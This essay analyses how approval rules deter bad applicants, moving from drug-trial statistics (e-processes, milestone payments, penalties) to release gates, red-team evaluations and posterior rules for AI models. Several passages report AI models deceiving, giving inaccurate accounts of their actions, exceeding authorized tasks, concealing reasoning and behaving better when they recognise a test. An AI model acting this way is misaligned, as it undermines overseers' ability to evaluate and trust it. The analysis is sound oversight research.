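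None of this applies directly to a trial that measures several outcomes of one treatment, such as survival and pain. In the 2025 version of the paper, Viviano and colleagues recommend that a single decision-maker combine the outcomes into one index and test that. The index should weight the outcomes statistically if they are different measures of the same thing, and by their value if they are separate benefits. Using a single index also prevents the company from presenting whichever outcome looks best.

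### Looking before the trial is over

A company that has paid for a trial can look at the data as they arrive. Suppose it may apply for approval at any of five evenly spaced points, and the regulator uses a 5% test each time. A useless drug has a 5% chance of passing at each look but about a 13% chance of passing at least once. If the trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug now expects a profit of about $3 million. With ten looks, the chance of passing rises to about 17% and the expected profit to about $7 million.

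Unlike repeating the trial, taking extra looks at the data costs the company nothing. If the company could keep adding patients at no further cost, even a drug with no effect would eventually pass any fixed cut-off. A regulator that knows the number of looks in advance can set a stricter cut-off for each one, but that number may change if the company wants to extend a promising trial or stop a hopeless one early.

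Chugg and colleagues ask which contracts deter null applicants, no matter how those applicants decide when to stop. In their version, the regulator announces an entry cost C and a menu of reward processes, each of which sets the reward for every possible sequence of results. A company pays C once, chooses a process, and decides after each round whether to continue, based on the data so far. The regulator may also announce its own stopping rule beforehand. The contract is null-deterring if no null applicant can expect a reward above C under any stopping rule.

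If the company receives its reward only when it stops, the contract is null-deterring exactly when every reward process, divided by C, is an e-process. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value no matter when one stops, so this extends the earlier result for single-trial contracts.

One can build an e-process from a series of fair bets. Suppose half of patients recover under the existing treatment. The evidence for a new drug starts at 1. Each recovery multiplies it by 1.4, and each failure to recover multiplies it by 0.6. If seven of the first ten patients recover, the evidence is then about 2.3.

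If the new drug is no better than the old one, the average multiplier is at most 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1, so the evidence is not expected to grow, whatever has happened so far. A null applicant therefore can't improve its average evidence by choosing when to stop. If 70% of patients recover, the average multiplier is 1.16, and the evidence typically reaches 20 after about 40 patients and 100 after about 60.

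A regulator that can only approve or refuse can use the same measure. If entry costs $10 million and approval is worth $100 million, the regulator approves when the evidence reaches 10. The chance that a useless drug's evidence ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, which is the deterrence level.

This freedom to stop at any time makes approval by any given date harder. Suppose a drug's effect would be 2 standard errors at the planned end of its trial. The drug passes a single 10% test at that point 76% of the time. If the company instead continuously monitors a likelihood ratio for the correct effect, the ratio reaches 10 by the planned end only about 60% of the time. A useless drug passes by then about 6% of the time rather than 10%, because the 10% limit also has to cover later false approvals. If the trial continues to twice its planned size, the effective drug's chance of passing rises to about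 85%.

### Payments along the way

A company may want to start earning before the trial ends, perhaps under a regional license. The regulator usually can't take back what the company has already earned, so the total reward must never fall, even if the evidence later weakens.

The regulator can't solve this by paying C times the highest level the evidence has reached. A useless drug could then have nearly a one-in-ten chance of $100 million and nearly a one-in-a-hundred chance of $1 billion, with chances of many amounts in between. Together these chances are worth far more than the $10 million entry cost.

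Chugg and colleagues instead propose milestone payments. The regulator fixes several levels of evidence and promises a payment the first time the evidence reaches each one. A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the evidence for a useless product has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching level a. A payment of r at that level is therefore worth at most r/a on average to a null applicant, and the contract deters null applicants if these amounts add up to no more than C.

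Suppose entry costs $10 million, and the regulator promises $100 million when the evidence reaches 20 and a further $500 million when it reaches 100. The budget is

100/20 + 500/100 = 5 + 5 = 10,

so the two payments use it up exactly. A null applicant can at best break even. A company whose drug helps 70% of patients would eventually collect $600 million if it could continue for as long as necessary.

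The regulator can also raise the payment gradually. In one schedule from the paper, the company's total reward is C × (√a − 1) once the evidence reaches a. The table compares the schedules for a $10 million entry cost.

| Highest evidence so far | One payment, if the company stops there | Two milestones, total | Square-root schedule, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $200m | $100m | $35m |
| 100 | $1bn | $600m | $90m |
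| 10,000 | $100bn | $600m | $990m |

The square-root schedule pays little at first because it reserves part of its budget for very strong evidence. Other schedules return half of the entry cost after the first round regardless of the data, which helps a company short of cash but leaves less for later milestones. The regulator's choice depends on how much evidence it wants companies to collect before they earn anything substantial.

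A regulator must deter null applicants while letting good applicants earn enough to make entry worthwhile. In the example with fair bets, a company can choose the size of each bet before it sees that round's result. Chugg and colleagues simulate a drug with a 70% success rate against a benchmark of 50%. When each round of delay reduces a payment's value by only 0.5%, a company that keeps the same well-chosen bet earns at least 98% of what the best possible strategy would. When each round of delay reduces a payment's value by 10% and most of the budget goes to the highest milestone, the bet that makes evidence grow fastest earns only 63%, while a larger bet chosen to allow for the delay earns 87%. Both bets require the company to know how good its drug is.

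The guarantee assumes that the company pays C at the start. Later costs don't weaken deterrence, but the contract doesn't reward the company for paying them. In an earlier contract, Bates and colleagues let the company pay for each stage separately and add the payment to its stake. Suppose it spends $10 million on a first stage that produces an e-value of 3, which gives it a $30 million license. If it spends another $20 million on a second stage with an e-value of 2, the license grows to (30 + 20) × 2 = $100 million. If the second e-value were 0.5 instead, the license would shrink to $25 million. The company can also withdraw money from the license between stages.

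That contract suits trials with expensive later phases, but it needs a fixed number of stages. With unlimited stages and funds, a company with a useless drug could raise its stake after every bad result until one success repaid all its losses. Chugg and colleagues avoid this problem by charging only once, so their contract can run indefinitely.

### Subsidies and access to future tests

Good applicants may still give up on a long trial that would have helped the public. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a regulator that subsidizes part of the trial's cost. Neither the regulator nor the company knows how good the product is. At each step, the company chooses how many patients to enroll, updates its beliefs and decides whether to continue. The regulator multiplies the e-values from successive steps and approves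 the product when the evidence reaches a fixed level, which caps the chance of a false approval.

The regulator pays the subsidy only if it approves the product, which preserves most of the deterrent. Suppose a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $100 million, and the subsidy covers half the cost. If the regulator paid the subsidy in advance, a null applicant would risk only $5 million, and the deterrence level would fall from 10% to 5%. If the regulator pays only on approval, the level falls to 10/105, or 9.5%.

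In simulations based on antibiotic development, Artola Velasco and colleagues find that their protocol can increase social utility by more than 35% compared with standard protocols that don't proceed in steps. The gain comes from the whole protocol, not the subsidy alone. Their measure of social utility includes the same public benefit for every approved product, whether or not it works, so only the cap on false approvals limits the harm from bad ones. They don't tie that cap to the company's costs, so a company that could test a useless product cheaply might still find it worth trying.

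A regulator can also make failure worse for a company without charging for it. Nguyen, Fallah and Jordan (2026), in *Incentive design in sequential statistical protocols*, consider a company that repeatedly decides how much effort to put into a project and whether to submit it. The regulator sees only the test results and never learns whether an approved project was good, but it can make its threshold depend on the company's record or bar the company from testing for a time. The company then has a reason to submit only its better projects, because a failure could reduce its future opportunities.

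Suppose a trial costs $5 million, approval is worth $100 million and the test has a size of 8%. A null applicant expects a profit of $3 million. If failure also leads to a timeout that costs the company $10 million in lost opportunities, the null applicant expects to lose $6.2 million. For a company whose product has an 80% chance of passing, the timeout lowers expected profit by only $2 million. The timeout raises the deterrence level from 5% to 15/110, or about 14%, so the regulator could loosen the test and still deter null applicants. But the timeout doesn't deter a company with only one product and no plans for another, and it delays the next product of a good company that was unlucky.

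## Whether the argument carries over to AI developers

An AI developer with a finished model is in much the same position as a drug company with a finished drug. It may know about faults that outsiders haven't found, and it earns far more if the product goes on sale. A release gate is a decision point where a model must meet a stated safety requirement before its developer deploys it. The null hypothesis is that the model fails the requirement, so a false approval is the release of a failing model. A reviewer tests the model and permits release only if a failing model would have been very unlikely to do as well.

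A low enough type I error rate would deter developers from submitting models they know are unsafe only if the conditions that make the argument work for drugs also hold for AI.

### What the developer still has to spend

Suppose a developer has spent $1 billion training a model, the tests required for release cost $10 million, and release is worth $10 billion. The developer can't recover the training money by not applying, so only the $10 million can deter it. The deterrence level is therefore 10/10,000, or 0.1%. A reviewer who wrongly included the training cost would set the level at about 10%, and a null applicant facing a 10% test would expect a profit of $990 million from applying.

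Even $10 million may be too high, because test results also help developers find and fix faults. If $8 million of the testing is useful to the developer regardless of the verdict, the level falls to 0.02%.

On the other hand, a refused developer can often repair its model and release it later, so submitting an unsafe model can gain it only time. If the repair would take three months and cost the developer $2.5 billion of the $10 billion, the deterrence level rises to 10/2,500, or 0.4%. A slow review deters little, because a developer that doesn't apply also earns nothing from the model during those weeks.

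A 0.1% test makes it harder for safe models to pass. With the data from the opening drug example, cutting the size from 5% to 0.1% lowers power from 80% to 27%. Restoring that power would take about two and a half times as much data. A drug company would have to enroll many more patients to get it, but an AI reviewer can often run more automated tests cheaply. The low error rate needed for deterrence is therefore less of an obstacle for AI than for drugs, provided that the tests measure the right thing.

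### What developers know about their models

Developers clearly have some private knowledge. In September 2026 OpenAI's own tests led it to drop its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its actions, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorized. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions.

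*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gives a similar account of both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some employees worry executives will put commercial interests first. The deterrence argument addresses this situation, in which people inside a company know about a problem and the company may apply anyway.

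But OpenAI withheld its model even though it didn't need government approval to release it. Concern about its reputation, lawsuits or safety must have made release unattractive. If so, release is worth less to a developer that knows its model is unsafe, and the true deterrence level is higher than the level calculated from ordinary revenue.

Anthropic's pause is weaker evidence of private knowledge. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company stopped the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the training delay as a precaution rather than a response to a particular risk. He also wrote of "costly delays", so the company was willing to give up revenue for safety.

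Developers know much less about rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million uses. A developer that runs 10,000 representative tests will see no failure 99% of the time, but a million uses a day would produce about one failure daily. Developers may not know everything their models have already done. Rai reports that OpenAI was still reviewing its newer models' actions during testing and said it might find more incidents.

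Approval is worth so much that a developer will apply even if it thinks its model is very unlikely to be safe. If a test has a size of 0.05%, half the deterrence level, and a power of 80%, a developer that thinks its model has one chance in a thousand of being safe has about a 0.13% chance of approval. That chance is worth $13 million, more than the $10 million cost of testing. The test deters only developers that are certain, or very nearly certain, that their models are unsafe.

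### Models that stay inside the company

Tetenov's model assumes that a product does the public no harm if it never enters a trial. This holds for an untested drug in a company's freezer, but it may not hold for an AI model, which the developer can use internally. Business Today notes that the Axios report links unreleased models to major incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic also told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

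A release gate might therefore deter a developer from applying and still leave the public exposed to the model. It could make matters worse if the reviewer's tests would have found a fault the developer missed. Amodei has called for mandatory testing and for risk assessments that cover models in internal use. If developers had to submit every powerful model for testing, deterring applications would no longer matter, and the reviewer would need a test that was good at detecting unsafe models.

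### Results that a reviewer can trust

The reviewer also needs real results from a test that the developer has paid for. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft law under which developers could pay independent evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome. The developer would then bear the cost of testing whether or not the model passed, and the evaluator would lose the most obvious reason to pass a bad model. An evaluator that hopes for repeat business might still be lenient.

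Honest evaluators can also give the wrong test. According to Business Today, some advanced models conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations of it, which makes dangerous behavior harder to detect. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the test misses the relevant kind of failure, so that an unsafe model is certain to pass. The test's true size is then at least 1%, however many questions it contains, and a null applicant expects a profit of at least $90 million. To have any chance of deterring this applicant, the reviewer would have to be 99.9% sure that the test doesn't miss this kind of failure.

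Cheap reruns also weaken the deterrent. Suppose the first test costs $10 million, mostly for set-up, and each further attempt costs $100,000. If an unsafe model has an independent 0.1% chance of passing each attempt, the developer needs about 1,000 attempts on average, and spends around $110 million to gain $10 billion. To deter reruns at this price, the reviewer would have to cut an unsafe model's chance of passing each one to 0.001%.

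Limiting each model to one attempt may not help if the developer can submit a slightly different one. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues warn in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) that developers who know the false-approval rate have a reason to train and submit many bad or borderline models whenever the expected revenue covers the cost. Developers can also practice on a public test and submit only the version that happens to do best. The reviewer therefore has to keep some questions secret and count closely related models as repeated attempts.

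### A reviewer that keeps to its rule

By November 2026 the United States did not require AI models to pass a government review before release, but legislators had proposed it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. In the House, the American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

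That exception could undo the deterrent. If the government misses the deadline with probability d and its test has size α, an unsafe model gets through with probability

d + (1 − d) × α.

If the government misses 5% of its deadlines (d = 5%), a null applicant can expect at least $500 million from a $10 million application, even if the test never makes a mistake. To deter null applicants, the government would have to miss fewer than one deadline in a thousand. The deadline protects developers from an agency that never decides, but hiring more reviewers to meet it would deter null applicants more than a stricter test would.

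Anthropic's draft bill has the opposite default: a developer could release its model unless the Commerce Department persuaded a judge to stop it. According to CNA, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Because the government would have to prove danger, a cap on the rate of wrongful blocking would protect developers but not deter them from releasing unsafe models. Even if the government blocked 90% of unsafe models, a developer that stood to make $10 billion from releasing one would still gain $1 billion on average by trying.

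A company's internal release review has a different weakness, because the company is both applicant and reviewer. OpenAI kept to its standard for GPT-6.1 Astra at a commercial cost, but it can change that standard. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and now has to manage investors' expectations. Teams at either company can't be sure that management will apply the standard when a release is worth billions.

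### A penalty for failing

A regulator could raise the deterrence level by making failure more expensive. Let c be the testing cost, b the value of release and F a penalty that the developer pays if its model fails. A null applicant expects

α × b − (1 − α) × F − c.

This is negative when α × (b + F) is less than c + F, so the size must be below

(c + F) / (b + F).

With c at $10 million, b at $10 billion and the penalty F at $500 million, the limit is 510/10,500, or about 4.9%, compared with 0.1% without a penalty. The timeout in the previous section for companies that fail a test worked the same way. A regulator could collect the penalty as a deposit and return it to developers whose models pass.

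The penalty also helps with reruns and badly designed tests. A rerun that costs $100,000 in testing now risks another $500 million, so the limit for reruns is still about 4.8%. If there is a 1% chance that the test is so badly designed that an unsafe model is certain to pass, the regulator can still deter null applicants by keeping the size below 3.9% in all other cases.

Liability after release is a much weaker substitute for the penalty at this stage. A null applicant that faces a 4.9% test will nearly always fail and pay the penalty, but it will only occasionally release an unsafe model and be exposed to liability. Without a penalty, a 4.9% test would deter the developer only if its expected liability for releasing an unsafe model reached about $9.8 billion.

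However, safe models sometimes fail the test too, and developers may be unsure that their models are safe. The table uses the same data as the drug example. For each penalty, the regulator sets the test's size just low enough to deter a null applicant with $10 billion at stake. The last column shows how confident a smaller developer, for which release is worth $500 million, must be that its model is safe before it applies.

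| Penalty | Size of the test | Power | Chance of being safe that the smaller developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 27% | 7% |
| $200m | 2.1% | 67% | 43% |
| $500m | 4.9% | 80% | 62% |
| $2bn | 17% | 94% | 83% |

Suppose the smaller developer has a safe model but believes there is only a 50% chance that it is safe. Without a penalty, the developer expects a profit of nearly $60 million and applies. With the $500 million penalty, its chance of passing is three times as high, but it expects to lose about $88 million and does not apply. An overconfident developer with a worse model might still apply.

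The regulator could reduce this problem by tying the penalty to the value of release. If the penalty is 5% of that value, the smaller developer risks $25 million and will apply even if its model has only a 2.4% chance of being safe. But the regulator then has to estimate each developer's gain, which developers have reason to understate. Any penalty also gives developers a reason to test thoroughly before they apply, because a failure they find themselves costs less than failing the regulator's test.

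### Which requirements a license can enforce

Singh and colleagues apply the license menus of Bates and colleagues to AI, with an entry fee C and a market limit R. The regulator sees only a model's outputs, not its weights or training data. They aim for what they call a perfect market outcome, in which every developer whose model meets the requirement enters and every null applicant stays out.

Their main theorem describes each model by the probabilities of its possible test results. It shows that a suitable menu exists exactly when the set of failing models is closed and convex. Closed means the set includes its boundary, so a model exactly at the limit fails. Convex means a random mixture of failing models also fails.

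Half of the proof follows from averaging. For any one license, a mixture of two models earns the average of what the two would earn, so if neither can expect to recover the fee, the mixture can't either. The set of models that a menu keeps out is therefore convex. It is also closed, because models that exactly break even stay out. So a menu can keep out exactly the failing models only if they form a closed, convex set.

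The other half starts with a closed, convex set of failing models and any model outside it. A flat boundary can separate the two, by a standard result in geometry, so some way of scoring test results gives the outside model a higher average than any failing model. The regulator can rescale the score so that it stays between 0 and R and no failing model averages more than C, while the outside model still does. The outside model's developer therefore enters. Repeating this for every model outside the set produces the menu.

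A single limit on an average, such as a harmful-answer rate, satisfies the condition, but a checklist usually doesn't. Suppose a model must give harmful answers to fewer than 1% of requests in each of two areas, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Model A has rates of 0.2% and 1.5%, and model B has 1.5% and 0.2%, so both fail. A service that sends each request to A or B with equal probability has a rate of 0.85% in both areas, so it passes.

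Singh and colleagues treat this as a loophole, because the developer has met the requirement without improving either model. The regulator can close it by banning all mixtures of failing models, but this also excludes any single model that produces the same results as a mixture. The regulator can instead limit a weighted average of the two rates. That requirement is enforceable, but a model with rates of 0% and 1.8% would average 0.9% and pass, even though it is worse than A on biological weapons.

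The theorem is less restrictive for large tests than it first appears. The averaging argument applies when the license depends on a single result, or when the developer picks A or B once for the whole test. If the service chooses again for each request, the reviewer can use many independent results to tell it apart from both models. Suppose the reviewer sends 40,000 requests in each area and applies a 5% test to each limit. The mixed service passes both tests about 87% of the time, while A and B almost never do. A regulator that is content with the mixed service could therefore enforce the checklist fairly well, although entry would still be unprofitable for developers whose models are very close to both limits.

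The paper's first experiment shows the same effect. In it, a developer mixes three forbidden distributions of test results in equal parts. A regulator that tests against each of the three separately licenses the mixture, but one that also forbids mixtures does not.

The second experiment uses photographs of land birds and water birds. In the training data, 95% of water birds appear against water, so a model can do well by looking at the background. The fee is 15 and the market limit is 250. A model trained to do well on every combination of bird and background earns a license that grows to the limit. An ordinarily trained model, which often relies on the background, doesn't earn back its fee. But the regulator defined the forbidden set using that ordinary model, mixed with random guessing. A reviewer deciding whether a model can be released wouldn't usually have the unsafe model's results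 in advance.

In a third experiment, the regulator allows a gap of up to 0.6 between two groups in how often the model gives a positive prediction, and the license grows or shrinks with each new pair of predictions. The statistic used to measure the gap overstates it, so a developer with a true gap of 0.5 scores about 0.58 on average. In the simulation, this is too close to the limit for the developer to profit, so it stays out even though it complies. Developers with gaps of 0.45 or less enter.

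As in the original menus, a license amounts to a test whose size is the deterrence level, C/R. A compliant developer enters if its chance of passing is above that level. At a deterrence level of 0.1%, a developer with a 0.2% chance would enter, and the regulator would almost certainly refuse it. A perfect market outcome therefore guarantees that the right developers apply, but many safe models may still not reach the public. The theorem also assumes that developers know how their models will perform and care only about expected profit. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that real developers may be cautious or not fully rational, and that the cost of proving compliance may favor large companies.

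### When the provider changes the model later

An approval gate tests the model that the developer submits, but customers may not get that model. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies a provider that promises an expensive model but can secretly send requests to a cheaper one. The buyer sees only the quality of the answers and can stop using the service at any time.

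Simple payment rules fail here. If the buyer pays for each success and leaves after the first one, the provider receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model that costs less per success. Velasevic and colleagues cite a public leaderboard of coding agents on which Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds on 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, but Opus costs about 3.4 times as much to run, or about 2.8 times as much per success. Paying only for an unbroken run of successes also fails if the buyer leaves after the first failure, because the provider then never gets paid.

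Their solution is to pay a fixed sum when the buyer leaves, but only if the record of successes and failures is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheaper one. The sum must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable whenever the buyer stops. For any stopping rule, this means at least

(cost that the provider saves by cheating) / (distance between the two models' records),

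where the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of possible records. Theorem 1 sets the payment at the highest value of this ratio over all the stopping rules that the buyer might use.

Suppose a task costs the provider $1 on the cheaper model and $3.36 on the better one, and the buyer might leave after a single task. The distance between the models' success rates is 0.61 − 0.50 = 0.11, so the payment for a success must be at least 2.36/0.11, or about $21. The provider then receives about $13 on average for honest service that costs $3.36, because one result is weak evidence of which model produced it.

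Because the buyer may not know how often each model succeeds, Velasevic and colleagues propose an audit that needs only a promised success rate. It is an e-process like the earlier one built from fair bets, except that it measures evidence against the provider. For a promised rate of 61%, one version multiplies the evidence by 0.82 after a success and 1.28 after a failure. If the buyer refuses payment only when the evidence is above 20, an honest provider has at most a 5% chance of going unpaid, no matter when the buyer stops.

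The audit starts by assuming that the provider is keeping its promise, so its cap on the error rate protects honest providers. At a release gate, the developer has to overturn the assumption that its model is unsafe, so the cap there protects the public from a failing model.

The incentives also differ. At a release gate, the developer already has a good or bad model and decides whether to apply. Under an anytime contract, the provider has already entered and decides which model to use, so the contract has to make honest service more profitable than cheating. The buyer can do this because it controls the payment. A safety regulator usually doesn't pay the developer, and the people an unsafe model harms may not be the developer's customers.

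A regulator might still use the audit after approval to check that a developer hasn't replaced the model it submitted. This would catch a replacement that gives worse answers overall, but it would miss a less safe one that performs just as well on ordinary tasks, unless the audit measures safety directly.

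## Error rates or posterior probabilities at the release gate

A reviewer who has tested a model can base the release decision on either of two numbers. The first is the size of the test. A gate that caps it at α guarantees, for every model that fails the requirement, that

P(pass | unsafe) ≤ α.

The second is the posterior probability that this particular model is unsafe:

P(unsafe | data) = P(unsafe) × P(data | unsafe) / P(data).

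The reviewer can calculate the test's size before any developer applies. To calculate the posterior, the reviewer needs a prior, P(unsafe), and has to wait for the test results.

### 2,995 clean trials

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a model is unsafe if it produces harmful output in at least 1 in 1,000 uses. The reviewer runs n independent trials that represent real use, and the model passes if none produces harmful output. A model exactly at the limit passes with probability 0.999ⁿ, and any worse model passes less often, so the test's size is 0.999ⁿ. The table assumes that every unsafe model is exactly at the limit and that every safe model produces harmful output in 1 in 10,000 uses.

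| | 5% size | 0.1% size |
|---|---|---|
| Trials needed | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| Chance that a safe model passes | 74% | 50% |
| Chance that a model that passed is unsafe, if half of applicants are | 6% | 0.2% |
| The same, if 95% of applicants are unsafe | 56% | 3.7% |

A clean run of 2,995 trials can therefore leave a 6% or a 56% chance that the model is unsafe, depending on who applied.

The posterior also depends on how often unsafe models fail. A flat prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so it gives the model a 99.9% chance of being unsafe before the test. After 2,995 clean trials that chance is 5%, because nearly all the unsafe models under this prior fail often and would have failed the test. The Jeffreys prior, another standard default, gives 1.4%. The test's size is 5% regardless of the prior.

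### The case for capping the error rate

A low enough cap on the type I error rate deters null applicants. If testing costs $10 million and release earns $10 billion, as in the previous section, a null applicant expects a profit of about $490 million from the 5% test and roughly breaks even on the 0.1% test.

A rule based on the posterior runs into the commitment problem. A regulator that accepts a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, and believes that only 5% of applicants' models are unsafe, would release every model without testing any.

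A capped error rate also doesn't require people to agree on a prior. A developer might say that 1% of models like its own are unsafe, while a critic says 95%. After the same 2,995 clean trials, the developer's posterior probability that the model is unsafe is below 0.1%, and the critic's is 56%. They can still agree that the test passes at most 5% of unsafe models, if both accept that the trials represent real use.

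The regulator can announce the cap in advance, and developers can budget for the number of trials it implies. It could also announce a posterior rule and its prior. That rule would amount to a test whose size might or might not be small enough to deter applicants. Developers would also have a strong incentive to lobby for a favorable prior.

A cap on false approvals doesn't ensure that safe models are approved, though, since a regulator that refuses everything also satisfies it. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) reports results for a system that decides when to release an AI's answer to a coding task. With a 10% cap on false releases, the system released no answers to the tasks classed as infeasible and released answers to 77% of the feasible ones. With a 20% cap, it released answers to 7% of the infeasible tasks and 99% of the feasible ones. The system judges single answers and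 has no applicants to deter, so the cap only protects the user.

### The case for reporting a posterior

A test that counts harmful outputs leaves out everything else the reviewer knows. Suppose a model passes 2,995 clean trials, and the reviewer then learns that it hid a harmful action from its developers during training. If such concealment is ten times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one, the posterior probability that the model is unsafe rises from 6% to 40%, while the size of the test stays at 5%.

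Posteriors can also guide the testing. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) updates the posterior after every answer, so the evaluator can run the next trial on the prompt whose outcome is least certain. The method also gives a posterior for the worst prompt. On three benchmarks, including one made up of attempts to get around a model's safeguards, at least one prompt almost never passes, which an average over all prompts would hide.

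Third, a posterior lets the regulator take the severity of harm into account. A 6% chance that a model is unsafe may be acceptable if "unsafe" means occasional rude answers, but far too high if it means help with a biological weapon. A test with its size fixed at 5% uses the same threshold in both cases. Manski made this complaint about drug trials.

These advantages matter most when the developer isn't trying to game the test, as when a company checks its own updates. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that their IT consultancy uses for systems that answer questions using a client's documents. The gate calculates the posterior probability that a new version's pass rate is more than 3 percentage points below the old one's. In the stricter of two settings, it promotes the new version if this probability is below 40%, and otherwise blocks it or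 sends it to a person for review.

In simulations with 20 to 200 test cases, this setting of the posterior rule promoted 22% to 35% of versions whose true pass rate had dropped by 5 points, far above a 5% cap. A naive rule that compared only the observed pass rates promoted 29% to 42%.

The threshold explains most of this. With a flat prior and a reasonable amount of data, a version exactly 3 points worse has about a 40% chance of getting a posterior below 40%, so the gate is roughly a test with a size of 40%. A 5% threshold would give a size of about 5%. With 200 test cases, that threshold would promote roughly 1% of versions that are 5 points worse, but only about 22% of unchanged versions. Consultants who want useful updates to go out and review whatever the gate holds back might sensibly prefer the 40% rule. I would not use that rule for a developer that could profit from a bad release.

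Both kinds of rule depend on the software that grades the answers. Zeloni and colleagues found that a cheap AI grader formatted its verdicts perfectly but detected unsupported answers only slightly better than chance. If a grader misses half of all harmful outputs, a model at the 1-in-1,000 limit passes 2,995 trials 22% of the time instead of 5%.

### Where the 915 trials come from

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out a posterior rule for red-team tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. The regulator should release the model if

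P(unsafe | data) / P(safe | data) ≤ 1/L.

With L = 100, this allows a posterior of just under 1%. The odds after the test are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the result is from an unsafe model than from a safe one. The likelihood ratio therefore has to be at most

1 / (L × prior odds).

The prior odds and the loss ratio affect the evidence a regulator needs only through their product. For example, a regulator with even prior odds and a loss ratio of 100 needs the same evidence as one with prior odds of 10 to 1 and a loss ratio of 10.

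Kaur finds that the regulator needs 915 trials without a harmful output when the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, the prior odds are even and L = 100. The number rises to 9,204 for an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000 and to 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. A test with 5% size requires 299 such trials at 1 in 100 and 2,995 at 1 in 1,000.

The 915 figure depends heavily on how often an acceptable model is assumed to fail. Kaur assumes 1 in 200 uses, half the unsafe rate, and a clean run is weak evidence for a rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100. If the acceptable model failed in 1 in 1,000 uses, 509 clean trials would be enough. The figure also assumes even prior odds, and would rise to 1,499 if 95% of applicants were unsafe.

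Under the same assumption, the clean-run rule rejects nearly every acceptable model. A model that fails in 1 in 200 uses has only a 1% chance of completing 915 trials without a failure. An unsafe model has a 0.01% chance, which gives the required ratio of 100. So 915 is the smallest number of trials at which a clean run is convincing, but it isn't a sensible design for a gate. With 4,000 trials, the same posterior rule would allow up to 22 harmful outputs, passing 72% of the acceptable models and about 0.1% of the unsafe ones.

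Even a rule this demanding may not deter null applicants. In the first example, where safe models fail in 1 in 10,000 uses, the rule requires 5,115 clean trials if the loss ratio is 100 and the prior odds are even. That test has a size of 0.6%, so a null applicant with $10 billion at stake would expect a profit of about $50 million.

### What a clean benchmark is worth

Kaur argues against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can support a claim about failures that happen once in 100 uses. But an unsafe model that fails once in 1,000 uses gets through all 520 requests without a failure 59% of the time. The largest of the eight benchmarks in the paper has 2,100 prompts, and the same model gets through all of them without a failure 12% of the time.

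These figures assume independent trials, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. If the 2,995 prompts came from templates used ten times each, and results from the same template had a correlation of 0.1, an unsafe model would pass about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, an expert's campaign provokes harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If a model had to withstand three independent campaigns, 0.1% of unsafe models and 73% of safe ones would pass, whereas only 50% of safe ones passed the test of 6,905 single prompts. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts the expert tries, because each prompt builds on the last.

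The reviewer can cap the error rate knowing only how often a campaign catches unsafe models, but to calculate a posterior it must also know how often the campaign provokes harm from safe ones. Kaur suggests measuring the catch rate on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. She writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none publish the result. If the model under test recognizes the campaign and behaves better, the true catch rate is lower than the measured one.

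### When tests miss the same faults

Three campaigns also provide less evidence than three independent ones would if a fault that escapes the first is likely to escape the others. Pollanen (2026) studies this problem in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, for a gate of many pass-or-fail tests, all of which a model must pass. Each test passes 30% of unsafe models and fails 5% of safe ones, and there are 100 unsafe candidates for each safe one. The goal is for 99% of released models to be safe. The correlation in the table is between the tests' underlying scores, taken separately among safe models and among unsafe ones.

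| Correlation between tests | Tests needed | Safe models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

If a reviewer assumes the wrong correlation, both the error rate and the posterior probability will be wrong. In another example, a team uses 12 tests to screen 500 versions of a model, ten of which are safe. At a correlation of 0.2, the gate passes about 0.1% of unsafe versions, and 6% of the versions that pass are unsafe. If the correlation is really 0.4, these figures rise to 0.9% and 38%.

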